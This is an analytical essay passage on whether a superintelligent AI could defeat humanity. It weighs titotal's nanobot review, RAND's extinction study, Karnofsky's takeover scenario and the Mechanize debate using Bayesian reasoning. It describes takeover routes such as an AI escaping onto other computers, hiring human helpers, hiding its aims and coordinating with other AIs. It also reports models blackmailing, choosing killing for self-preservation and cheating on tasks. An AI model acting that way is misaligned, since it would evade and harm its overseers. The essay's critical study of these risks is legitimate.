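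Yudkowsky gives others credit for advance predictions. In a later conversation with Ngo, he counted the success of the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had worked on it, because Amodei seemed to have predicted something like it. Someone who argues from unspecified plans could earn the same kind of credit by writing down which defences the next generation of AI systems will get past and which they won't.

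### The same standard for both sides

Someone can also defend the argument by naming a mechanism. Yudkowsky himself demands this of people who are optimistic about controlling AI. His discussion with Shah starts from his complaint that optimists describe their plans too vaguely. He says they imagine an AI handing over designs for revolutionary machines when asked how powerful it will be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it will be. Once they specify a single AI that does a single job, he says, it turns out not to be both powerful and safe.

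Critics can apply this test to the AI's own plan. A defender may picture weapons beyond human science when asked how an AI could overpower armies, and then a program quietly earning money on rented computers when asked why nobody would notice. Each answer is reasonable alone, but a successful plan has to be both powerful enough and well enough hidden at every stage, including when the program builds the weapons. People have examined several plans closely enough to ask whether the parts fit together.

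### Machines made of diamond

Yudkowsky's best-known example is "diamondoid bacteria", imaginary microbe-sized machines made of a diamond-like material that could copy themselves. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines whether an AI could build them. The author is a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale but doesn't claim to be a specialist in this technology. For the experimental side, titotal questioned Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who has worked on it.

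The review covers published research on building such materials by pressing atoms into place one at a time or in small groups. It discusses how far experimenters got, what stopped them, and how much machine learning might speed up the work. Nobody has come close to building a self-copying machine of this kind. titotal thinks it very unlikely that even a highly capable AI could invent one quickly, because so much of the remaining work would be in the laboratory.

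A powerful computer doesn't remove the need for experiments. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms but can't solve them exactly for large structures, so they use approximations. Often only a measurement shows where an approximation is wrong. Each round of making something, measuring it and correcting the design takes time and equipment.

Defenders reply that a much better reasoner would need fewer rounds of experiments. It might learn more than we can from existing measurements, and it could choose the designs whose behaviour is easiest to predict. It needs only one design that works, and it could arrange for many experiments to run at once. Critics answer that some facts aren't in the existing data. Physicists, for example, needed particle accelerators to find out how matter behaves at high energies, and couldn't have worked it out from measurements made at low energies. Both points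 are sound. Which matters more depends on the particular design, and nobody has one to examine.

One commenter on *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the copy of the review on the forum LessWrong, called the review broadly a non sequitur, saying its evidence didn't help to settle the disagreement about AI. There, titotal answered that the review examined one method Yudkowsky had proposed and never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole.

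If titotal is right, an AI could not surprise the world with diamondoid machines soon after becoming capable, though it might still develop them over a longer period or use something else. But the review weakens the common defence that these machines are a lower bound and that a superintelligence could probably do more. An example can serve as a lower bound only if it is achievable. If diamondoid machines aren't, the lower bound is only what people already know how to make.

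### The last 800,000 people

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the study in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers started from the hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by finding a single convincing scenario.

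RAND worked through three scenarios, in which an AI started a nuclear war, spread diseases or deliberately changed the climate. It could not show that humanity would definitely die out in any of them, but it couldn't rule that out either. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the conclusion that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. AI could still do enormous damage if somebody programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

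Much of the difficulty is that there are so many people in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would leave

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

survivors, and some of them would live in remote places. To cause extinction, an AI would have to deal with those people too. It would also have to deceive people for long enough to prepare, gain control of physical equipment, and keep itself running after the engineers who maintained its power stations were dead.

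These requirements are useful because they apply beyond the three scenarios. Any plan that kills nearly everyone needs machines that can run and repair themselves, whatever the cause of death. Engineers can check how close machines are to doing this, and governments can decide which systems to keep under human control.

But defenders can reasonably reply that only a conclusive threat would refute the hypothesis, so a plan with a 30 percent chance of success wouldn't. The researchers were also humans looking for a plan that a superintelligence might find, so their failure to find one is only modest evidence that none exists.

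Most importantly, an AI could defeat humanity without making it extinct. The survivors in the calculation would be unable to take back control. An AI might also prefer to keep most people alive and working, in which case it wouldn't need machines that can operate without them. RAND's results count against the claim that a superintelligence could easily kill everyone, but much less against the claim that it could take power.

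### Three hundred million workers

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses this broader idea of defeat, which includes people being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He argues that AI could defeat humanity in this sense without inventing anything beyond human abilities. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

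The calculation relies on the fact that creating an AI takes far more computing than using it. From a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky takes figures for an AI that arrives around 2036. Training it requires 10^30 operations, and running one copy requires 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training would therefore be enough for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of work by a single copy. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is a little over 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies for one year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google when he wrote, and about 6 percent of all people of working age.

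He expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and work out how to run more copies on each one. He compares copies that coordinated against us to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

The argument answers two common objections. An AI doesn't need to be a genius to be dangerous, and it doesn't need a body, because it can pay or persuade people to act for it. The argument also gives critics specific claims to check, starting with the numbers. If training took only 10^26 operations and each copy needed the same computing power to run, the same calculation would give about 32,000 copies instead of 300 million. A developer could rent more computers, but the initial number of copies would be closer to a company's workforce than a nation's population.

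Karnofsky considers the objection that people could switch the computers off. He answers that a large population of AIs would probably "find some way to achieve security from human shutdown". His argument names a mechanism elsewhere, but at this decisive point it relies on an unspecified plan. He then suggests, as examples, that the AIs might recruit people to rent property for them, pretend to be still doing their normal work, or gain a government's protection. He thinks that once they had a safe base, they could build up enough strength that people would hesitate to attack it.

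He answers other objections more briefly. Having many companies and governments with their own AIs wouldn't help, he says, if the AIs cooperated with one another instead of with their owners. People would probably see warning signs, but revolutions have warning signs too, and fighting can still break out suddenly when rebels see a chance to win.

These answers all assume that AIs in different places would coordinate, an assumption Karnofsky states openly. It is a legitimate assumption about the AIs' goals, but coordination is also a practical problem. The AIs would have to recognise one another, agree on when to act, and trust that none of the others would report them. This might be easier if they were copies of one system, but they would then have the same weaknesses, so investigators who learned how to expose one copy might be able to expose them all.

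Karnofsky's scenario is also open to Elster's complaint about theories that fit everything. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for their opportunity, so good behaviour doesn't count against the scenario. Karnofsky does expect scattered incidents of AIs causing trouble, but we would also expect those from badly designed AIs with no common purpose. Signs of coordination would be better evidence, such as AIs at different companies covering for one another or sending money to the same unexplained accounts.

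### What can be checked

Once somebody names a plan, people can ask what it would use, how long it would take and who might notice.

| Plan | What it needs | Time and experiments | Where people might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamondoid machines | Equipment that can put atoms in place reliably | Probably long, with many experiments on materials nobody has made | Laboratories and their suppliers |
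| Killing every human | Control of dangerous systems, and machines that can run without people | Varies by scenario, but the AI must also deal with scattered survivors | Critical systems, laboratories and factories |
| Many copies of a human-level AI | Vast computing power, income, human helpers and coordination | Long enough to gather resources, but with no need for new science | Data centres, payments, recruits and AIs that inform on the others |

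Secrecy and speed often conflict in such a plan. An AI that waits can prepare more quietly, but it gives people more time to find it or to replace it with a newer system with different goals. If it hurries, it has to buy more equipment or recruit more people at once, which is harder to hide. A defender who says only that the AI would be patient, or only that it would be fast, hasn't yet shown that it could be both secret and fast enough.

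When a named plan fails, the reason for the failure determines how many other plans are affected. A fault in one design leaves other plans open, but the need for experiments would slow any plan that relies on a new technology, including technologies that titotal never considered. The need for machines that maintain themselves rules out, for now, any plan in which the AI kills the people it depends on and intends to survive.

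A plan that avoided these difficulties would use existing technology, leave most people alive and, ideally, not require the AI to win over other AIs. Karnofsky sketches such a plan for a world in which people have been cautious and run only a few human-level AIs. One of them escapes onto other computers, makes a few copies of itself, and gets human helpers to earn money and rent more machines. From outside, the operation might look like an ordinary investment business. Neither titotal's review nor RAND's three scenarios have much bearing on this plan, but it depends on abilities that people can test separately in today's AI systems, such as breaking into well-defended computers, keeping helpers loyal for months and hiding where the money goes.

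## How far the argument should move a belief

People can look for the computers, money and helpers that a named plan would need, but an unspecified plan leaves them nothing in particular to look for. Someone who hears the unspecified-plan argument has observed nothing new, so the argument can only be as convincing as its premises.

An argument that offers no new observations can still be useful, because people often fail to notice what follows from things they already believe. Someone who has never studied Chomp might give even odds that the first player can force a win on a bar with 100 rows and 101 columns. After following the strategy-stealing proof, they should be almost certain, although nobody has played a game and the proof relies only on rules and logic they already accepted.

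In the dispute about AI, people doubt the premises. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that all three are true: a winning plan exists, the AI will find it, and the AI can carry it out. They should give the AI at least a 30 percent chance of winning if it tries. If they had been giving it 5 percent, the argument shows that their estimates are inconsistent, but not whether they should raise the 5 or lower the 30.

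The premises are also hardly more obvious than the conclusion. Apart from victories by luck, an AI wins exactly when a plan exists and the AI finds it and carries it out, so the three premises together are nearly equivalent to the conclusion. Splitting the claim up lets people collect evidence about each part, but the splitting is not itself evidence for the claim.

### What would a designer want?

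In *Natural Theology* (1802), William Paley argued that living things are so well made that an unseen intelligent designer must have made them, just as a watchmaker must have made a watch. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who found a gap in this argument, reads it as comparing how probable the human eye is if a designer made it with how probable it is if a mindless process did.

The claim "an intelligent designer made it" isn't enough to determine the first probability, which also depends on what the designer wanted and could do. A designer who wanted animals to see, and who could build anything, would probably have given them eyes. But the designer might have wanted them to find their way by smell and not bothered with eyes, or might have wanted them to see but not known how to make an eye. We know what people use watches for and what watchmakers can do, but nobody has comparable knowledge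 about a designer of living things.

Paley's followers could add that the designer wanted animals to have exactly the eyes they have, and was able to make them. The design hypothesis would then predict those eyes with certainty, but a similar assumption could make it fit any observation. If animals had no eyes, someone could add that the designer wanted them blind. Sober therefore insists on independent support for auxiliary assumptions, the extra assumptions a hypothesis needs before it predicts anything observable. There must be some reason to believe them other than that they make the hypothesis fit.

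Sober applies the same rule to critics of design. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that no sensible engineer would have made the panda's "thumb", a clumsy enlarged wrist bone. Sober answers that Gould was also assuming he knew what the designer wanted.

Boudry and Leuridan, in *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong*, reply that Sober's rule is too strict because it would forbid everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. Suppose an archaeologist digs up an unfamiliar bronze box full of gears, and the box is her only evidence about what its maker wanted. She can still sensibly conclude that somebody made it, and guess that it tracked the Moon. She can test that guess by counting the teeth on the gears, since their numbers should match the Moon's cycles if she is right. Sober could answer that she already knows a lot about people. But similar reasoning seems sound for Arbital's alien machine,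 even though we know nothing about its builders.

Boudry and Leuridan think the design argument is testable and fails, because it conflicts with the evidence and doesn't explain many biological facts from a few assumptions. They seem right that an assumption can be reasonable before it has independent support. But somebody still has to check it against further evidence, as the archaeologist does when she counts the teeth. On either view, an assumption deserves no credit if it fits only the observation that suggested it.

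Claims about a future AI need auxiliary assumptions too. The unspecified-plan argument stipulates the AI's goal, so its defenders need to support only their assumptions about what the AI could do and what is within its reach. But anyone who uses the behaviour of today's systems as evidence also needs assumptions about goals. A year of good behaviour counts against the danger if a dangerous AI would be careless or impatient, but hardly counts if it would hide its aims until it could win. Sober forbids defenders from assuming concealment because it protects the claim, and critics from assuming carelessness because it refutes the claim. Researchers could find independent evidence for or against either assumption, for example by checking whether AI systems notice tests and behave differently outside them.

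### What should earlier systems show?

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. They think a theory about AI trained with today's methods should predict something about the systems that come before superintelligence, though they say it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence itself. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for much the same kind of prediction.

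Most of Barnett and colleagues' essay is about AI preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Nobody could easily have predicted that natural selection would produce humans who enjoy ice cream, and they expect the preferences AIs get from training to be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can adjust only the genes, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network, which gives engineers much finer control. A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum copy objects that engineers hardly use that control, since in practice they choose a fairly simple scoring rule and let a standard procedure change the network.

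Barnett and colleagues also dispute six lines of evidence from the book's online appendix, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as signs of "alien" drives:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote computer worms.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
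- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is distinctly human behaviour, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They conclude that the list fits a theory of "human drives" better. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

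A LessWrong user, S.K., answered the essay point by point. ChatGPT's GPT-4o model developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit, which is hard to attribute to a human drive. Grok started calling itself Hitler after an xAI employee instructed it only not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and few people would react to such a request that way. S.K. also finds little comfort in human drives, because ordinary human drives did not stop Germans from supporting the Nazis. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum agrees that an AI's preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

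If both theories make blackmail about equally probable, blackmail favours neither. The spirals are only modestly better evidence for something alien, because Yudkowsky and Soares's theory led people to expect odd behaviour without specifying what kind, and a great many behaviours would have counted as odd.

Another reader of the forum copy makes a similar point about AIs that cheat to get a high score. Researchers had seen this before Yudkowsky wrote about AI safety, though some people credit him with predicting it. In a 1998 experiment, programmers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and forgot to punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres and collected the reward on each lap. A correct prediction is no reason to prefer one theory to the others if everyone in the field already expected the result.

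The six cases that Barnett and colleagues discuss are evidence about whether an AI would try to defeat humanity. Even if they are right about all six, an AI that did try might succeed.

### Cookies at the office

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could doubt anybody's friendliness this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be plotting to poison everyone, but the plot is implausible without specific evidence for it. They think the idea that today's AIs are hiding murderous aims is implausible for the same reason.

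Suppose that one coworker in a million is planning to poison the office, and that a poisoner is ten times as likely as anyone else to bring in cookies today. By Bayes' rule, the cookies raise the probability of a plot from one in a million to about one in 100,000, which is still low enough for everyone to eat them safely. The plot remains implausible because its starting probability was so low, and that starting probability comes from long experience of coworkers. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs more capable than people. Barnett and colleagues are right that mere compatibility with a plot is no reason to suspect one, but the cookie example doesn't show how suspicious of AI people should be to begin with.

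Barnett and colleagues make a more serious charge, that Yudkowsky and Soares fit their theory to any result. They say the two men did not foresee language models or predict that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly, yet maintain that their theory was always compatible with what happened. They add that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, although millions of people use AIs daily in situations that the AIs' training never covered.

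S.K. answers that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. A reader on the forum says that some dangers should appear only in very capable systems, and that "there's no empirical evidence" doesn't answer a logical argument. The second point would hold if everyone accepted the argument's premises, but asking for evidence is a good reply when people doubt a premise about how AIs will behave.

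Defenders can legitimately treat bad behaviour as more informative than good behaviour, but they can't say that bad behaviour supports their view and good behaviour means nothing at all. Suppose that 5 percent of the AIs that would eventually turn on us misbehave in a certain test, compared with 1 percent of those that wouldn't. Misbehaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 5, while good behaviour has a ratio of 95/99, or about 0.96, which counts very slightly against the danger. If a hundred independent tests all went well, the combined ratio would be about 0.016, which is strong evidence of safety. Tests of one AI aren't independent, though, because an AI that is hiding its aims will probably hide them every time, so a hundred good results from the same AI would be weaker evidence than that.

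### One try or many

Only one part of the Mechanize essay bears directly on whether an AI would win. Barnett and colleagues, like Kraus, doubt that there will be a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs that engineers must control on the first try. They imagine parents using genetic engineering to make each generation of children a little more intelligent. The descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else easily, but people would have had many generations to notice problems. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle stage.

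Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about dragons. If people enslaved young dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly they grew up, because the adults would one day act together and burn their owners to death. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help make them safe. They prefer the evidence from OpenAI's models, which became much more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them.

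That record is evidence about models that could not have defeated anyone. The middle stage would give better evidence, but perhaps less of it than Barnett and colleagues hope. S.K. points out that an AI that doesn't think it can escape or take over may not bother to try, so the most informative AIs would be those that overestimate their chances. If AIs in the middle stage judge their chances accurately, there could be a long period with few attempts to learn from.

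### Starting from one in ten

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent, that a superintelligent AI would succeed if it tried to take power from humanity. The ratios below show how much different kinds of evidence could change those odds. The starting odds and all the ratios are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards | An observation that might earn it |
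|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% | A chatbot helps someone with a tax return. |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 | about 14% | An AI breaks into a well-defended computer network. |
| 10 | 10 to 9 | about 53% | An AI wins a long, realistic contest for control against prepared defenders. |

An AI's help with a tax return has a likelihood ratio of 1 because we would expect it just as much if the claim were false. Hearing the argument again from someone who has no new information also has a ratio of 1.

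The break-in should move the belief a little more. Perhaps it had a 60 percent chance of happening if the claim is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. The ratio is small because an AI could be excellent at break-ins and still lose to a government that cut off its electricity.

To have a ratio of 10, an observation must be very surprising if the claim is false. Suppose the organisers of a simulated conflict give an AI few resources and let experienced defenders use other AIs and take their time. If the AI's chance of winning is 50 percent when the claim is true and 5 percent when it is false, a win has a ratio of 10.

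Its defeat would matter as well. The ratio would be 50/95, or about 0.53, and the probability would fall from 10 percent to about 5.5. The two possible results balance exactly. At the start, the AI's overall chance of winning the contest is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095

and the average of the two later beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is, is

0.095 × 0.526 + 0.905 × 0.055 ≈ 0.10

This makes precise the complaint about theories that fit any result. Anyone who would become more confident if the AI won must become less confident if it lost. Someone who plans to explain away a loss therefore can't count a win as evidence.

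Several small ratios can combine into a large one. Six independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 11, which is enough to take someone from 10 percent to 56. But multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the observations are independent. AI's successes in chess and mathematics might each justify a small ratio, but they partly reflect a single fact, that computers do very well where they can practise endlessly or check their own work. Someone who counts that fact six times will be far too confident.

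The ratio also depends on what each person expected. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) imagines two people who disagree about the wider risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. The sceptic puts it at one in a million and the worried person at 10 percent. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day, which the sceptic had thought 1 percent likely and the worried person 80 percent. Hickman suggests that the sceptic's estimate might rise to one in a thousand and the worried person's only to 10.2 percent.

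She is right that the sceptic should move by a larger factor, but her figure for the sceptic is impossible. The catastrophe and the cyberattack together can't be more probable than the catastrophe alone, so

probability afterwards ≤ probability before / probability of the event

The sceptic's probability can rise at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, and the worried person's can rise at most to 12.5 percent. Hickman also calls the sceptic's change tenfold, which is possible. A tenfold rise would take the sceptic to one in 100,000 and correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 10. The same ratio would take someone else from 10 percent to 53 percent, but it leaves the sceptic almost certain that nothing terrible will happen. Two people can therefore agree on what an observation shows and still disagree about how likely the danger is.

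### Everyone will find a way

Before changing their beliefs because of the argument, people can test it by replacing the AI with another agent. "The AI will find a way past any defence" has the same form as "the defenders will find a way to stop any attack" and "researchers will find a way to make AI safe". The first two can't both be true of the same contest, so the form alone isn't enough to make a claim credible.

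Each side tends to accept its own argument from an unspecified plan and ask the other side for details. Yudkowsky wants optimists to specify how they would control a superintelligence, but he doesn't think he has to specify how it would win. Barnett and colleagues call his theory unfalsifiable, but they also don't specify the corrections they hope engineers will make when they notice problems. They support this hope with the record of earlier models, just as he supports his claim with what intelligence has achieved so far.

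Someone who believes one version of the argument and doubts another needs to point to an advantage that justifies the difference. The AI's obvious advantage is its greater intelligence, but researchers have a head start, control of the computers, and thousands of people who can work on different approaches. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the researchers must succeed at the first attempt. An AI that would lose its freedom after a failed attack must also succeed at the first attempt.

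The size of an advantage can matter more than who has it. Suppose a computer system has 20 weaknesses, and the defenders find and repair each one with a probability of 95 percent. The AI then finds each remaining weakness with a probability of 50 percent, and one is enough for it to get in. Each weakness lets the AI in with a probability of 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. If the weaknesses are independent, the defence holds with a probability of

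(1 − 0.025)^20 ≈ 0.60

If a defence has 20 possible weaknesses and the defenders have an independent 95 percent chance of repairing each one, an AI capable enough to find every remaining weakness reduces the chance that the defence holds to 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If the chance of repairing each weakness is 99.5 percent, the defence holds against the same AI about 90 percent of the time. The same superintelligence would therefore have a large advantage over the first group of defenders and a small one over the second.

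These numbers are invented, and a real AI might look for a weakness outside the computer system, such as an inattentive security guard. Real defenders might also have an AI to help them search. But the example shows that the result depends on how thorough the defenders are as well as how intelligent the AI is, so people need to know more than "It is much more intelligent than we are."

### Uncertainty and safety

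If the argument alone should change people's beliefs so little, critics may think they can ignore the danger. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has two replies.

Astral Codex Ten's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains that critics apply standards to AI risk that they use nowhere else. Some say that nobody may predict an unprecedented kind of catastrophe, but then worry about global warming or falling birth rates. Others demand a precise mathematical model of when and why AI would destroy us, but have no such model for their own fear that AI will entrench biases or erode trust.

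This argument is a good answer to anyone who rejects the claim about AI only because it lacks a model or a precedent. It doesn't support the claim, though, because a critic could become consistent by worrying less about birth rates instead. The evidence may also differ from case to case, since people have already seen biased AI systems, for example.

Alexander himself gives the best reason for ignoring such claims, and admits that he does it all the time. When people warn that sperm counts are collapsing or that all the insects are dying, he assumes they are probably wrong and gets on with his life, though believing them would mean changing everything. Without this habit, he says, people would have upended society dozens of times to prevent disasters that never came. To prevent overpopulation, they did sterilise millions of people by force. But the same habit also left people unprepared for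 COVID-19.

The habit amounts to giving low starting odds to any alarming claim one hasn't investigated. That seems reasonable, as long as evidence could still raise those odds. Alexander thinks AI deserves more concern than sperm counts, but he puts the chance of a catastrophe below 25 percent. He concedes that he knows no simple rule for deciding which warnings to take seriously.

Alexander's other reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, appeared on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. The economist Tyler Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, that an existential catastrophe is one distant possibility among many, and that we should go ahead. Alexander summarises this argument as "we have no idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine".

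He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and that uncertainty wouldn't be reassuring. Listing 99 harmless reasons for the visit wouldn't show that the chance of disaster is 1 percent, because the reasons aren't equally probable. With that method, anyone could make the danger look as small as they liked by thinking of more harmless reasons.

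Past cases don't settle the matter either, because they support opposite conclusions. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, which suggests that AI is safe. But Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and these suggest that AI will replace us. Two readers of the Mechanize essay on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed in the same way. One thought it extremely unlikely that a single agent would soon dominate everyone else, because even Elon Musk's fortune equals only about half a percent of the value of all listed companies. The other answered that our ancestors were not especially powerful until one jump in intelligence let them spread across the world.

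Alexander also recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so the lack of evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 1. If many researchers had looked carefully for spread, their failure to find it would have been good evidence that the virus didn't spread. Likewise, the lack of a demonstrated plan for defeating humanity is reassuring only to the extent that capable people or machines have looked for one.

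Alexander goes too far, however, when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. Ignorance doesn't justify 50 percent any more than it justifies zero. A person who knows nothing about AI could give 50 percent to the claim that it would win. They could also give 50 percent to each of the three premises and, if they treated these as independent, arrive at 12.5 percent for the claim. The answer depends on how they divide the question, which is Alexander's own objection to the list of reasons for the starship's visit.

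### Whether governments can use such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept most of what Alexander says about uncertainty and don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. But they argue that nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of AI existential risk, so governments shouldn't act on these estimates.

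They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but AI has no comparable set of past cases. Astronomers can combine a physical theory with records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one occurs, but nobody has such a theory for superintelligence. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously from person to person. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert still gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters were close to zero.

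Forecasters can often point to their track record instead of explaining their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor show why a track record is not enough for very small probabilities. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. A second forecaster, G, knows the same things but never reports less than 1 percent. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, G overstates it by a factor of 10,000. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1 percent, and G scores almost as well as F on those, so their track records look nearly the same.

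The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecast by the square of its error. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a thousand, and F forecasts 0.001 while G forecasts 0.01. If the event doesn't happen, F's penalty is 0.000001 and G's is 0.0001. A difference this small is hard to detect among the much larger variations in the scores of other forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure of F scoring better than G. With the logarithmic score, which is also common, it would take about a hundred million.

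The result affects people choosing between probabilities of 1 percent and one in a million. It doesn't affect a dispute between someone who thinks an AI would probably lose and someone who thinks it would almost certainly win, because ordinary scores easily distinguish 10 percent from 90 percent. The main obstacle to settling that dispute is the lack of similar events to score.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low. They think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify it to them, so the burden of proof falls on those who use high estimates to argue for restrictions. That is a reasonable principle about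 the use of power, but it doesn't affect how large the danger is, so someone could accept it and still believe that a superintelligence would probably win.

Hickman replies that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers, and that "negligible" and "not urgent" are just vaguer forecasts. She gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. Forecasters on Metaculus put the probability at 34 percent on 15 December 2021, at 45 percent in late January and at about 70 percent by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing articles that said it wouldn't happen. The example supports forecasting, but these forecasters could watch Russian troops gather and knew within weeks whether they had been right, and people forecasting a conflict with a superintelligence have neither advantage.

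Governments still have to choose policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them to choose ones that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their blog, AI Snake Oil, asks how they can know that restrictions would increase the risk if the probabilities are so unreliable. He accepts policies that would help if the risk were negligible, but thinks they should also help if it is high. These two requirements can conflict. A rule that companies must report serious accidents costs little and is useful even if no AI could ever defeat humanity, but it might be far too weak if the chance were one in five. A government that chooses only such a rule is acting as if the chance were low, even if it never states a probability.
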